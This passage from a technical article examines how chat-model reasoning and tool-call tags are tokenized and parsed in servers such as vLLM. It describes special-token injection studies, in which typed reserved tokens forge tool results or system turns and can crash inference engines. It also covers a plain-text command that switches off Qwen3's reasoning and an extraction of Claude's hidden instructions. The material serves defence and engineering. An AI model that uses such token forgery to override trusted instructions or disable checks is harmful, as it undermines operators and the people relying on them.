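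To check this, Zhan and colleagues applied the earlier measure to their own data. Like Deng and colleagues, they kept only cases in which the reserved version succeeded and plain words failed. They then split the markers into single characters. The probability fell from 99.998 to 99.860 per cent on Qwen3-8B, which closely reproduces the earlier result, but from 95.5 to 55.7 per cent on Llama.

Counting successful attacks on Qwen3-8B gives a very different result. Splitting the markers into single characters lowered attack success by 54 points compared with a control that had as many extra tokens. In Zhan and colleagues' version of the probability measure, the prompt contains the beginning of a tool call, and the model only has to name the tool. The measure therefore cannot detect when the model would not have called a tool. Deng and colleagues' number may well be accurate, but it does not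 support their conclusion that special tokens are unnecessary.

The 54-point figure is much larger than the 8 points in the table because Qwen3-8B recognises the markers less well when they are encoded as single characters, which is an unusual way to encode text. The Hugging Face option uses the tokenizer's normal pieces, so the 8-point figure better indicates what the option achieves.

The effect also appears in complete agent tasks. On 409 pairs of user task and attack from AgentDojo, the identity gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3 model. These gaps are smaller partly because the attack succeeds less often to begin with. In simulated banking tasks on Llama, splitting the markers reduced attack success from 22.5 to 6.7 per cent.

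Zhan and colleagues studied open-weight models on servers whose operator controls the tokenizer. Hosted services may encode typed markers differently. A forged think tag may gain similar authority from its reserved ID, but the experiments tested markers for turns and tools, so they do not measure how much.

### What the standard option leaves out

The Hugging Face option splits only tokens that the tokenizer's configuration marks as "special". Developers can also add tokens to the vocabulary without that mark. Such a token keeps its single ID, and the tokenizer raises no error.

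On Qwen3-8B, the think tags are not labeled as special tokens, and neither are the markers around tool calls and tool results. Deng and colleagues list the think tags among Qwen's special tokens, which fits how the template uses them, but the option to split special tokens applies only to tokens with the label. An operator could turn it on, check that it splits the turn markers, and wrongly assume that it also splits the think tags.

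Zhan and colleagues audited the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers load without custom code. Many models share a tokenizer, so the 400 used 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 of the models, the option left at least one tool-protocol token intact. Tool-protocol tokens include the markers for tool calls and tool results and the tags around reasoning. The auditors counted a token only if someone could get its ID into the prompt by typing its string in a message.

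The number of exposed tokens varies by family. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 13, GLM-4.5 has ten and Qwen3 has six, while Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss have none. The problem affects 64 per cent of the models, partly because many popular models descend from a few families, but it still affects about half of the distinct configurations.

These tokens matter because agents receive untrusted text through the tool channel. Zhan and colleagues forged a tool result using only markers that the option leaves intact, and found identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tested. With reserved IDs in place, this attack succeeded less often than a forged system turn, which the option prevents. The difference was 18 to 51 points, depending on the model.

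Their proposed fix is to encode trusted and untrusted text separately. For untrusted text, the server uses a copy of the tokenizer that no longer searches for the strings of added tokens, whatever their label. This needs no retraining and deletes nothing, so a document about chat templates would still reach the model in full. However, the server must keep track of which text is untrusted. A few tokenizers, such as Kimi-K2's, need a further change because some of their reserved IDs belong to the base vocabulary.

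The defence appears to do little harm to ordinary use. The new encoder changed no tokens in the attack-free tool outputs tested, 545 from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent. The model completed 69.0 per cent of harmless tasks with the defence and 64.9 per cent without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The test was too small to detect a loss of much less than 14 points, but the unchanged tokens suggest little or no loss, since the model receives the same input with or without the defence.

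Filtering reserved tokens does not stop an attacker who searches for substitutes. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, such a search restored most of the attack success that the defence had removed.

Few developers use even the partial protection. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe 2025, Ding, Xu and colleagues put the share of open-source models that turn the option on at about zero per cent, and said that the software for running models would not start with it on. A simple switch is also poorly suited to this, because if a server applies it to the whole prompt, it splits the genuine markers that the chat template has inserted.

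### Crashes and unrelated replies

A reserved token in the wrong place can also break the program that runs the model. Ding and colleagues found that servers acted on certain reserved tokens even when they arrived as plain text in a user's message. The software looked for the kind of data those tokens normally mark and failed because it was missing. In some systems only the sender's request failed, but in others a single request crashed the whole engine, so one user could interrupt the service for everyone sharing the server.

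Ding and colleagues attribute the flaw to control tokens and user data sharing one stream, and compare it to SQL injection, as Karpathy did. But the crashes come from conventional code that accepted a token without checking that the matching data existed. They can happen even when the model misinterprets nothing, and developers can fix them by adding that check. By the time of the talk, vLLM, Google, NVIDIA's cloud service and Microsoft had fixed the problem. Four other open-source projects had not responded to the report, and the developers of another, MLX, did not consider it a vulnerability. Meta classed it as a fault that affected only the person who sent the request.

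The team then went beyond crashes and tested whether reserved tokens could expose or alter another user's conversation. They built a program that sent large numbers of varied inputs, and it found no case of either. They had tested the systems only from outside and called for deeper research, so this result makes an easy leak less likely but doesn't rule one out.

The same worry arose over DeepSeek in May 2026, when typing a think tag produced replies unrelated to the user's message in four of seven trials. Such replies can look like part of someone else's conversation. DeepSeek blamed hallucination triggered by a special token and reported no sign of a data leak. This explanation is plausible because, when the user's typed tag reaches the model as a reserved token, the model may continue from a structure that isn't there and can invent both a question and its answer.

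Sixty runs on a local machine did not reproduce the behaviour, but they used a different, smaller model, so they give little evidence about the hosted one. They also could not have shown a leak between users, because the machine had only one user. No one can tell from the text of an odd reply whether a model invented it. Only DeepSeek's records could show whether a leak occurred, so the claim that none did depends on the company's word.

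### Controls written in plain text

Some controls have no reserved token. An operator can turn off Qwen3's reasoning through a software setting, but the model also responds to a short command typed in the prompt. This command is ordinary text, so a tokenizer cannot distinguish legitimate uses from unwanted ones.

Olejnik, in *Prompt Injection and Mode Drift in Qwen3*, tested the command on a 14-billion-parameter version. He typed it once, then kept sending the same short message without it. The model still returned empty think blocks for several turns before it reasoned again. He had limited the model's context, the amount of text it can read at once, to 500 tokens, and concluded that the command kept working until it dropped out of the context.

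A person chatting with their own copy of the model may want this. It becomes a problem when an application relies on the reasoning to check something before it acts, because whoever writes the input can turn the check off. Olejnik advises operators to remove the command from users' text and model developers to put the control in the system's configuration.

In another of his tests, the model got stuck in a loop, writing closing think tags with scraps of answer between them. Olejnik asked whether this might break parsers that strip the tags, and warned developers not to assume that an output contains only one think block. His few informal trials show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

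Mistral changed its reasoning tags from plain text to reserved tokens, according to *Native*, a page of its documentation. The June 2025 version of Magistral (2506) wrote think tags as strings and returned the reasoning and answer in the same type of content. Versions 2507 and 2509 use control tokens and return the reasoning in separate chunks. Developers had to adapt software written for the older format.

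The model card for version 2507, reproduced in Mistral's *Magistral Small 2507 GGUF*, gives two reasons for the new tokens. The tokens make the reasoning easier to parse, since a program can look for an ID instead of a string, and they prevent confusion when a prompt contains the tag's text. The card reports no measurements of either benefit, but both follow from the design if the tokenizer treats a typed tag as ordinary text.

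That condition explains why the card for the next version, Mistral's *Magistral Small 1.2*, says that the think tags are special tokens that "must be encoded as such". The card also tells developers to treat Mistral's own library, mistral-common, as the authority on the format. Its sample code sends the passage between the tags in the system prompt as a separate chunk labelled "thinking", so the message's structure shows where the reasoning belongs. If a server instead joined everything into one string and searched it for reserved tokens, a tag typed by a user would again get the same ID as a real one.

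## One output read differently by two parsers

Even when each tag has its own ID, a parser still needs a rule for missing tags. vLLM 0.10.2, from 2025, has separate parsers for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5. Both look for the same pair of think tags, called OPEN and CLOSE here, but they treat incomplete output in opposite ways. vLLM has since redesigned its parsers, but the older code is short enough to check by hand.

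Suppose a user asks what 17 times 6 is. The model works out that ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 42, and answers 102. Its output could reach the parser in four forms:

- Well formed: OPEN, the working, CLOSE, the answer.
- Opening tag missing: the working, CLOSE, the answer.
- Cut off: OPEN and the working, with the length limit reached before CLOSE.
- No tags: only the answer.

In normal mode, the server sends the complete reply at once. The R1 parser's function for this mode removes OPEN if present, then treats the text before CLOSE as reasoning and the text after it as the answer. If there is no CLOSE, it treats everything as reasoning. The streaming function applies the same rule piece by piece, so it hides text until CLOSE arrives, even if OPEN never appeared.

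The GLM parser's normal function first checks whether the output contains both tags. If either is missing, the whole output becomes the visible answer. The streaming function cannot make this check, because CLOSE has not arrived yet when it processes the first words. It shows text until it reaches OPEN, hides text until CLOSE, and shows the rest.

| Output | R1 parser, both modes | GLM parser, normal mode | GLM parser, streaming |
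|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed | Hides the working, shows the answer | Hides the working, shows the answer | Hides the working, shows the answer |
| Opening tag missing | Hides the working, shows the answer | Shows the working, CLOSE and the answer | Shows the working and the answer |
| Cut off before CLOSE | Hides the working, shows nothing | Shows OPEN and the working | Hides the working, shows nothing |
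| No tags | Hides the answer, shows nothing | Shows the answer | Shows the answer |

The streaming results assume that each token arrives in its own piece. Both parsers drop a tag that arrives alone, so when the opening tag is missing, the GLM parser streams the working and the answer with nothing marking the boundary between them. If CLOSE arrives in the same piece as other text, the user also sees the tag.

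The parsers give the same result only for the well-formed output. The other three outputs are parser differentials, and the GLM parser's own results for the cut-off output are inconsistent.

### Who writes the opening tag

Most of the disagreement comes from the models' chat templates, and each parser suits its own model. According to a comment in the R1 parser, DeepSeek-R1 no longer generates OPEN because its template now puts the tag at the end of the prompt. An R1 output that starts in the middle of the reasoning is therefore normal, and one without CLOSE is probably unfinished reasoning. GLM-4.5 writes OPEN itself, and the operator can switch its reasoning off. With reasoning off, an output with no tags is an ordinary reply, and the GLM parser's comment for this case reads "thinking is disabled, just content".

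A parser cannot tell from the output alone which assumption is right. If the template has put OPEN in the prompt, an output with no tags could be reasoning that stopped before CLOSE or an answer written with reasoning switched off. The request records whether reasoning was on, so a parser could use it to tell the two apart. Both normal functions receive the request as an argument, but neither uses it.

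vLLM's users ran into this as soon as they tried Qwen3, whose reasoning can also be switched off. mofanke (2025), in *[Bugfix] add qwen3 reasoning-parser fix content is None when disable*, dealt with replies that came back empty when users turned reasoning off and kept the R1 parser. Qwen3's template had put an empty pair of tags in the prompt, the model wrote only an answer, and the parser filed the answer as reasoning. mofanke added a Qwen3 parser that, like the GLM one, treats everything as the answer unless both tags are present. vLLM adopted it on April 29, 2025.

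A day later, another developer, chaunceyjiang, reported the reverse problem under mofanke's change. He had turned reasoning on and requested a reply in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The component that enforces JSON acted from the first token, so the model never wrote a tag. Two runs, one with each parser, produced the same 309 tokens of JSON. The R1 parser put them in the reasoning field, and the Qwen3 parser put them in the answer field. chaunceyjiang thought the R1 parser was right because reasoning was on, and his test script, which read the JSON from the reasoning field, crashed with the Qwen3 parser. But the JSON was the answer he had requested, and most clients would have read it from the answer field.

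A new model version can break a parser that used to work. *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues*, a thread on vLLM's forum, describes what happened when a user wrote "Hello, how are you?" to GLM-4.7 in December 2025. The visible reply began with six numbered steps of reasoning, in which the model considered three greetings and rejected one as "too robotic", followed by CLOSE and the greeting itself. The server was using the GLM-4.5 parser. QwertyJack explained in a later proposal for a separate GLM-4.7 parser that the model generates OPEN under the GLM-4.5 and 4.6 templates, but the GLM-4.7 template puts it in the prompt. GLM-4.7 had followed its format correctly, but the parser was written for the old one.

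The forum's automated assistant called this a problem with the model or its template and advised changing the template. chaunceyjiang (2026), in *[Frontend] Support GLM-4.5 / GLM-4.7 with enable_thinking*, instead blamed an incorrect implementation of the GLM parser. The fix, which vLLM merged on January 6, 2026, made the parser take account of whether the request had enabled reasoning. He described it as "more of a workaround", but it does supply information the old parser lacked, which is a better basis for a decision than the absence of a tag.

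The *glm4 parser* in vllm-mlx, a project that runs models on Apple computers, uses a different rule. It separates the reasoning from the answer if it finds CLOSE, even without OPEN, and treats output with no tags as an answer. This handles both the GLM-4.7 greeting and a reply with reasoning switched off. It would still show unfinished reasoning if the template had put OPEN in the prompt, because that output has no tags either.

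### Characters and token IDs

In vLLM 0.10.2, the parsers' normal functions search the text for the characters of a tag, while their streaming functions search the token sequence for the tag's ID. According to a comment in vLLM's code, searching for the ID is faster.

Usually the two searches find the same tag. But a model can spell out a tag in ordinary tokens, such as when it quotes one while reasoning about a question on chat templates. In normal mode, the parser would split the output at the quoted CLOSE and show the rest of the reasoning. When streaming, it would ignore the quoted tag and wait for the real CLOSE. An operator who tested only one mode would not notice the difference.

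A token's ID can also be in the sequence while its characters are missing from the text. By default, vLLM removes reserved tokens from the text before the parsers run. vLLM's *muse glimmer reasoning parser* is for a model that marks its messages with these tokens. According to a comment in the parser, removing them merges the reasoning into the answer, so the parser turns the default off for its own requests.

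vLLM's gpt-oss parser avoids part of this problem. For each new piece it parses the complete sequence of IDs twice, once without the piece and once with it, and sends the client the difference. Repeating the work is wasteful, but the parser does not have to remember its position from one piece to the next.

### Failing open and failing closed

When an output's structure is unclear, a parser can show the text (fail open) or withhold it (fail closed). The R1 parser fails closed. The GLM parser fails open in normal mode but fails closed when streaming output that is cut off. vLLM's parser for IBM's Granite models, which looks for English phrases instead of tags, has the same inconsistency. Its documentation states the normal-mode rule that if the output does not have the expected form, "all content is considered non-reasoning content".

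When a parser fails closed, most users see a blank reply, though on a self-hosted server the client can still find the text in the reasoning field. A blank reply may also break other software. FutureSkyFly found in *[Bugfix] Fix forced tool_choice crash when reasoning_parser consumes all content* that vLLM crashed on requests that required a tool call if the reasoning parser had taken the whole output, because the code for required calls expected text in the answer field.

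Failing open exposes reasoning, sometimes a lot of it. In *thinking_token_budget silently ignored*, a bug report about vLLM 0.18.0, a user processing a document page by page described responses of 53,685 and 36,849 characters for the two densest pages, with no think tags and no valid JSON. The user concluded that the text was reasoning and that the model had never reached the JSON. The setting meant to limit reasoning apparently had no effect.

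If the reasoning may contain confidential instructions, failing closed is safer, because the operator can retry a blank reply but cannot take back text that someone has read. If the operator only wants a tidy screen, a long reply that includes the answer is more useful than no reply. The GLM parser's mixture is hard to defend for either purpose, because the client chooses whether to stream and the operator gets both policies without having picked either.

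A parser can also avoid some of these guesses by using information the server already has. Besides the reasoning setting, the server has a record of whether the model stopped by itself or reached the length limit. The normal functions of the R1 and GLM parsers do not receive this stop reason, although it would help them recognise a cut-off output. Later versions of vLLM have a separate step for streams that end before the reasoning does.

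### Tool calls next to the boundary

The tool-call parser also needs the position where the reasoning ends. If the tool-call and reasoning parsers are not coordinated, one can consume or overwrite text that the other needs.

In *Reasoning content leaks into content field when tool calls are present (Nemotron)*, Thump604 asked NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super about the weather in Paris through vllm-mlx. The model made the right tool call, but its reasoning appeared in the visible answer, tags included, and the reasoning field was empty. Replies without tool calls were correct. Thump604 saw the same fault with Qwen 3.5 models and suspected that the tool parser processed the response before the reasoning parser could extract the tagged text. The report does not confirm this cause or include a fix.

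When output is streamed, parsing can also depend on which tokens arrive together. Servers often use speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Accepted tokens then arrive in batches, and one batch can contain the end of the reasoning, CLOSE and the start of a tool call. Code that works when CLOSE arrives alone may never have been run on such a batch.

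In May 2026 several developers traced lost reasoning in vLLM to chunks of this kind. Alex-ai-future (2026), in *[Bugfix] Preserve reasoning, content, and role fields on streaming boundary delta transitions*, sets out the steps:

1. The reasoning parser takes the last words of the reasoning from the chunk and puts them in the message for the client.
2. It finds CLOSE and records that the reasoning has ended.
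3. Because the reasoning has ended, the server immediately runs the tool parser on the rest of the chunk.
4. The tool parser creates a new message, which replaces the first one, and the last words of the reasoning disappear.

The bug appeared only at some chunk sizes. ashwing (2026), in *[Bugfix] Preserve reasoning in streaming deltas spanning phase boundary*, tested the same output in chunks of three, four, five and six tokens, and the old code failed with four and five. The other sizes presumably split the output at points that didn't trigger the bug. A developer who tried only one size could easily have missed it.

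At least four people proposed repairs. QingZhou-YangHY, who submitted *[Bugfix] Fix streaming boundary delta losing content and role fields in DelegatingParser*, reported that vLLM merged one of the others on May 23, 2026. The basic repair is to save the first message and combine it with the second. This is meant to stop the server losing a few words of hidden reasoning, but an automated reviewer warned that an early version of Alex-ai-future's repair could put the entire reasoning block in the visible answer when no tool parser was in use.

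Losing the end of the reasoning can matter even though the user was never going to read it. Some providers require clients to send reasoning back after a tool call, and a client can only return what it received. The model would then continue its task from a plan missing its last few words.

mondaylord (2025) found an older bug in vLLM's streaming code that could drop the first token of a tool call after the reasoning ended. In each round, the code handled either reasoning or tool calls, but not both. When CLOSE arrived, the code marked the reasoning as ended but skipped the tool-call branch until the next round. mondaylord rewrote the logic so that the server could handle both in the same round.

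Moonshot's Kimi K2 model puts its tool calls in a section that begins with one marker, and each call inside begins with another. jscaldwell55 (2025), in *[Bugfix][Model] Prevent special token leakage in KimiK2ToolParser streaming mode*, found that stray text between the two markers reached the client. The parser treated text as ordinary output whenever the number of tool calls started equaled the number finished. Both numbers are zero before the first call, so the parser passed on text that was already inside the tool section. jscaldwell55 reported that agent frameworks such as LangChain failed when internal markers appeared in text that should have been plain reasoning.

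The repair made the parser track whether it was inside a tool section and added a small buffer for markers split across two chunks. Because a section that never closed might make the parser suppress everything after it, jscaldwell55 also made the parser leave the section after 8,192 characters. vLLM merged the change on November 17, 2025, but the limit cut off long tool calls, which are common in programming because a single call may contain a whole file. In March 2026 jscaldwell55 wrote a new version with a default limit of 512KB that operators could change. Such a limit turns a parser that fails closed into one that fails open after a while, and whoever sets it has to guess how long a legitimate call can be.

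A model can also write a tool call on the wrong side of the boundary. jatseng-ai reported that GLM-5.1 wrote tool calls inside its reasoning when the prompt exceeded about 8,000 tokens, and that vLLM's parser left them in the reasoning field instead of returning them as tool calls. The proposed fix would have moved complete calls from the reasoning into the tool-call field. This would have recovered misplaced calls, but it would also have sent the client any call the model had written only as part of its reasoning, and the client might have run it. The developers closed the proposal without merging it.

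### JSON rules that wait for the reasoning to end

A program that reads a model's answer often needs valid JSON. The server can guarantee this by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format. Reasoning is ordinary prose, so the server must wait until the answer begins before enforcing the format. SGLang, another open-source server, also does this. The operator's choice of reasoning parser determines which tag SGLang treats as the end of the reasoning.

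In vLLM 0.10.2, the enforcer first checks whether CLOSE's ID appears anywhere in the prompt. If it doesn't, the enforcer leaves the output unrestricted and searches the whole sequence for CLOSE after each step. Both checks use a function in the reasoning parser that finds the end of the reasoning, but its result does not always match how the parser's other functions split the output. For example, if the prompt contains no CLOSE and the model writes an answer with no tags, the GLM parser shows the text as an answer, but the enforcer still treats it as reasoning and never applies the JSON rules to it.

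Searching the entire prompt can also switch enforcement on too early. Some templates keep the model's earlier reasoning during a series of tool calls, so the next prompt already contains a CLOSE. As this code is written, the enforcer would then require JSON from the first token, which would prevent the model from reasoning before it answers.

The streaming code had the opposite problem. In the discussion of mofanke's Qwen3 parser, the user YorkSu pointed out that the streaming code looked for CLOSE only in the model's output. With reasoning off, the template had already put CLOSE in the prompt, so the code could never find it. YorkSu reported that JSON requests with reasoning off failed with both the R1 and Qwen3 parsers.

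Searching the whole sequence after every token is also inefficient. *[Frontend] Improve the performance of is_reasoning_end* (chaunceyjiang, 2025) makes the function search backwards from the end, which raised output by only about 0.3 per cent in the author's test. chaunceyjiang had wanted to check only the new tokens, but different parts of the server passed the function different stretches of the sequence. A later version of vLLM checks only the new tokens when deciding whether to start enforcing JSON, which made it possible to miss CLOSE.

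oneraghavan (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix reasoning end token missed by should_advance under async scheduling*, explains how. To find the new tokens, vLLM took the number of tokens it had processed and subtracted the number of placeholders it had reserved for tokens still to come. This gave the wrong position when the server combined speculative decoding with asynchronous scheduling, in which it plans the next step before the current one has finished. In a case from production, a batch of four tokens included CLOSE, but the search began one position after it. vLLM never registered the end of the reasoning, so it never enforced JSON for that request. The 0.10.2 code would have found CLOSE, because it searched everything.

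oneraghavan's repair passed the new tokens directly to the check. Another developer, huanghuan3, then noticed that this was too late for any tokens that followed CLOSE in the same batch. The model had already written them without restrictions, so the answer could still start with formatting that is not JSON. The enforcer also had no record of those tokens. If the model had already written the opening brace, the enforcer might require another, and two braces in a row make the JSON invalid.

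oneraghavan withdrew the repair in favour of a more thorough one. That proposal splits each batch at CLOSE before the server records it, checks the tokens after CLOSE against the JSON rules and removes any that break them. A later version of vLLM's code still contains the faulty subtraction. That alone does not show that the bug survived, because the more thorough proposal only added code and would have left the subtraction in place.

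Newer models have made this harder. According to a post in the NVIDIA forum thread *The latest community version appears to be buggy*, servers used to force every model to write tool calls as JSON, even those, such as Qwen 3.6, that had learned a different format in training. Developers have started enforcing each model's own format, but their first attempts triggered new bugs in speculative decoding and at the switch from reasoning to a tool call.

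### The client, and whether anyone exploited these bugs

Even if the server splits the output correctly, the client has to read the right field. vLLM renamed its reasoning field from "reasoning_content" to "reasoning" and told developers to update their code. A client that reads only the old field may find no reasoning and have none to send back in the next turn. The server that returned the GLM-4.7 greeting in December 2025 still sent both fields, which would have helped older clients, but both were empty because the parser had put everything in the answer.

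Developers found all the bugs described here by accident, through ordinary requests such as a greeting or a question about the weather. None of them demonstrated an attack or tested whether an outsider could cause the same failures on purpose. In the reported leaks, the reasoning went to the person who had made the request, which matters most when it contains instructions that the operator wanted to keep from that person. The missed CLOSE exposed no reasoning, but it could cause trouble for an application that relies on the server's JSON rules and acts on the answer without checking it again.

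## Boundaries the model itself writes wrongly

A parser can follow its rules and still split an output in the wrong place, because the model writes the tags. The model may leave out a tag, or write one only to discuss it. It may also keep reasoning after putting a closing tag where the format requires one. Two parsers can split all these outputs identically and both be wrong about where the reasoning ends.

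### Tags that never arrive

A missing closing tag often means that the model ran out of tokens. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured how often this happens when models write programs. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and let each write up to about 32,000 tokens per task. They counted an overflow if the model used all of these without closing its reasoning.

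On EvalPlus, a set of short programming tasks, the larger Qwen3 models almost never overflowed, while NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B overflowed on 27.7 per cent of tasks. On harder benchmarks, some models overflowed on more than half of the tasks. Three of the models also overflowed often when they only had to predict the input of a short function, so long programs were not the only cause.

Twist and colleagues detected a loop, defined as a repeating stretch of at least 2,000 characters with at least three full cycles, in 94 per cent of the overflows. Their models always chose the most probable next token, which tends to encourage repetition, but loops also occur when models choose tokens partly at random. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, used partly random selection and a limit of 4,096 tokens on a multiple-choice test. Between 2.8 and 6.8 per cent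 of outputs from five open models lacked the closing tag, mainly because of repetition.

A higher limit does not help if the model stops by itself in the middle of its reasoning. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, found many such cases after fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B (training the finished model further on a narrower task, here chemistry questions). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the fine-tuned model left its reasoning unclosed in 55.1 per cent of outputs, but only 0.4 per cent of outputs reached the limit. In the other unclosed outputs, the model had written the token that ends an output. A server would record that the model stopped normally, so a parser that used this record to spot incomplete reasoning would miss these cases.

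In agents, one missing tag can cause errors in later turns. A developer's post, *qwen3.6-enhanced.jinja* (2026), describes a Qwen3.6 model that began tool calls without first closing its reasoning. The chat template could not find the end of the reasoning, so on the next turn it inserted an empty reasoning block followed by the whole raw text, including the unclosed tag. The model then read a history in which tool calls seemed to belong inside reasoning. The developer blames this history for later tool calls that the software ignored.

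The same site's *Stable tool calling for Qwen 3.5 27B/35B on vLLM* (2026) describes a similar decline. After a few tool calls that looked fine, the model began making calls mid-reasoning and writing closing tags without opening tags. Smaller models did this more often than those with 122 billion parameters or more. Both posts report one operator's experience and give no counts, but the explanation is plausible because models tend to continue patterns in their context.

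### Tags that the model only mentions

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is crowded" uses the word to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Quotation marks usually show the difference in writing, and a human reader can often work it out without them.

A program that strips reasoning cannot tell a think tag that marks a real boundary from one written as an example. If a model writes a think tag while explaining what the tag does, the program will usually act on it, even if it is in quotation marks.

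njpearman ran into this problem in 2024 while getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recite its instructions for Artifacts. According to *Claude can't tell you what it's thinking*, the reply stopped just before the point where the antThinking tag should have appeared, hung for a while and ended in a network error. The same thing happened at a second passage that contained the tag. The model could recite the rest of the instructions, and it could also write the word antThinking without its angle brackets. Whatever caused the stall recognised only the exact tag.

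njpearman first suspected a guard that kept the instructions secret, but decided that there was none and that one would have been out of character for Anthropic. The explanation njpearman settled on is a guess. A program may have watched the stream for the opening tag, held back everything after it and waited for the closing tag. The sentence in the instructions mentions the opening tag without a closing one, so such a program would have waited until the connection timed out. This fits the symptoms well, but other faults could produce them too.

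A model that quotes the closing tag while reasoning can expose the rest of its reasoning. In one documented case, a DeepSeek model was reasoning about its own control tokens and wrote the token that ends its reasoning. The interface left reasoning mode early and displayed the remaining reasoning as the answer. Similarly, a model that mentions the token for the end of its output can cut off its reply before answering.

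A format check would not have caught DeepSeek's error, because the output had reasoning, a closing tag and more text after it, just like a correct one. Only a reader who understood the sentence could tell that the model was talking about the tag rather than using it. Surveys that count missing or unclosed tags would record this output as well formed, so their figures are little help in estimating how often models quote their own tags.

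### Tags that do not stop the reasoning

Reasoning takes a lot of computation, so some servers cut it short by writing the closing tag for the model. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested two methods for deciding when to do this. DEER pauses when the model writes "Wait", a common sign that the model is reconsidering, and asks for a trial answer. If the model's confidence in that answer is above 95 per cent, DEER ends the reasoning. DynaSoR asks for a trial answer every 256 tokens and ends the reasoning when three in a row are consistent.

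Koh and colleagues ran four models on 2,087 questions from five benchmarks: four of maths problems (GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They inserted the closing tag at the point determined by each method, then let the model write its answer.

The models often kept reasoning instead. The clearest sign was a second closing tag, written later in what should have been the answer. With DEER, a second tag appeared in an average of 33.9 per cent of outputs from QwQ-32B and 16.3 per cent from R1-Distill-14B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The rate was below 3 per cent for Qwen3-14B and the smaller R1-Distill-1.5B. A second tag never appeared when a model had closed its reasoning by itself.

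The model tended to restore more reasoning when the server had removed more. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-14B rarely wrote a second tag when DEER had cut less than a fifth of its reasoning, but did so in about 40 per cent of cases when DEER had cut more than nine tenths. The text before the second tag was also longer when DEER had cut more, with a correlation of 0.67 across 168 outputs.

That text also read like reasoning. In eight affected outputs on AIME, the median length was 4,674 tokens before the model's last closing tag and 463 after it. "Wait" appeared a median of 22 times before that tag and not at all after it. A parser that splits at the first closing tag would put all of this in the visible answer.

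Koh and colleagues suspected that the models paid too little attention to the inserted tag. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model gives every earlier token *j* a score *s*ⱼ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

The experimenters added a constant α to the inserted tag's score while the model wrote its answer. This multiplies the tag's term in the formula by exp(α), which is about 7 for α = 2 and about 55 for α = 4. They used α = 4 for R1-Distill-14B and α = 2 for the other models. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks, without and with the extra attention.

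| Model | Method | Outputs with a second closing tag (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DEER | 2.2 → 0.1 | 1,059 → 557 | 42.5 → 48.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DynaSoR | 2.5 → 0.0 | 1,127 → 386 | 43.2 → 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | DEER | 16.3 → 3.8 | 1,252 → 667 | 73.3 → 75.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | DynaSoR | 28.4 → 13.0 | 1,761 → 1,065 | 74.0 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.4 → 0.2 | 917 → 832 | 82.9 → 82.6 |
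| Qwen3-14B | DynaSoR | 2.9 → 1.5 | 1,786 → 1,297 | 73.3 → 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9 → 28.0 | 2,282 → 2,213 | 83.2 → 81.1 |
| QwQ-32B | DynaSoR | 22.8 → 14.8 | 2,055 → 1,615 | 84.2 → 80.3 |

Second tags became rarer and answers became shorter in every row. The effect was specific to the closing tag. On R1-Distill-14B, giving the same boost to the opening tag or to a token ten places earlier made no clear difference, and boosting the token just before the closing tag made things worse.

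But the extra reasoning had been useful. On the 99 MATH-500 outputs where R1-Distill-14B had written a second tag under DEER, the added attention lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 79.8 per cent. The model had apparently been making up for reasoning that the server removed too early.

Koh and colleagues also blocked the model from writing a second closing tag. This necessarily eliminated second tags, but the average answer grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens and accuracy dropped by about four points. The model was still reasoning in the answer but could no longer mark where that reasoning ended, so counting closing tags alone would have missed the problem.

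Attention does not explain everything. QwQ-32B responded least to the change. When Koh and colleagues gave it an empty reasoning block, it should have answered at once, but it still wrote its own closing tag in 60.3 per cent of outputs. They attribute this to a habit learned in training.

### What a closing tag shows

A parser needs only the position of the closing tag to split the output, but the tag does not guarantee that the text before it is reasoning or that the text after it is an answer. In training, the tag comes at the point where a model finishes its scratch work and starts addressing the user. A tag the model writes itself is therefore good evidence that the reasoning has ended, while one inserted by a server shows only that the server ended the reasoning section.

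The same gap appears when an operator switches reasoning off. NVIDIA's *reasoning parsing* page warns that the setting only changes what the chat template writes, and that some models may reason anyway. Ronacher describes older models that, with reasoning disabled, wrote their thoughts into commands for a command-line tool, where a reasoning parser would not detect them, and discarded the output.

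More often, the model puts its reasoning in the visible answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 model configurations on 2,415 questions about images, with reasoning on and off. A separate model checked the visible answers for leaked reasoning, needless repetition, contradictions and unsupported displays of analysis. Answers with at least one of these faults were consistently more common with reasoning off, by up to 48.64 percentage points. Leaked reasoning and repetition were the most frequent faults.

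None of the interfaces returned a separate reasoning field when reasoning was off, so a model that drafted and corrected itself had to do so in the visible answer. Wang and colleagues chose prompts that provoke these faults, so their figures do not measure how common the faults are in ordinary use.

### Can better training remove these errors?

Training helps, but these failures are not only a problem of immature models. NVIDIA's developers saw the second closing tag a year before Koh and colleagues' study, while building a model whose users can limit its reasoning. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) explains that the server inserts the closing tag at the first line break after the limit, or after 500 more tokens if there is no line break. With short limits, many outputs contained a second closing tag, and the model made up for the lost reasoning by writing longer answers.

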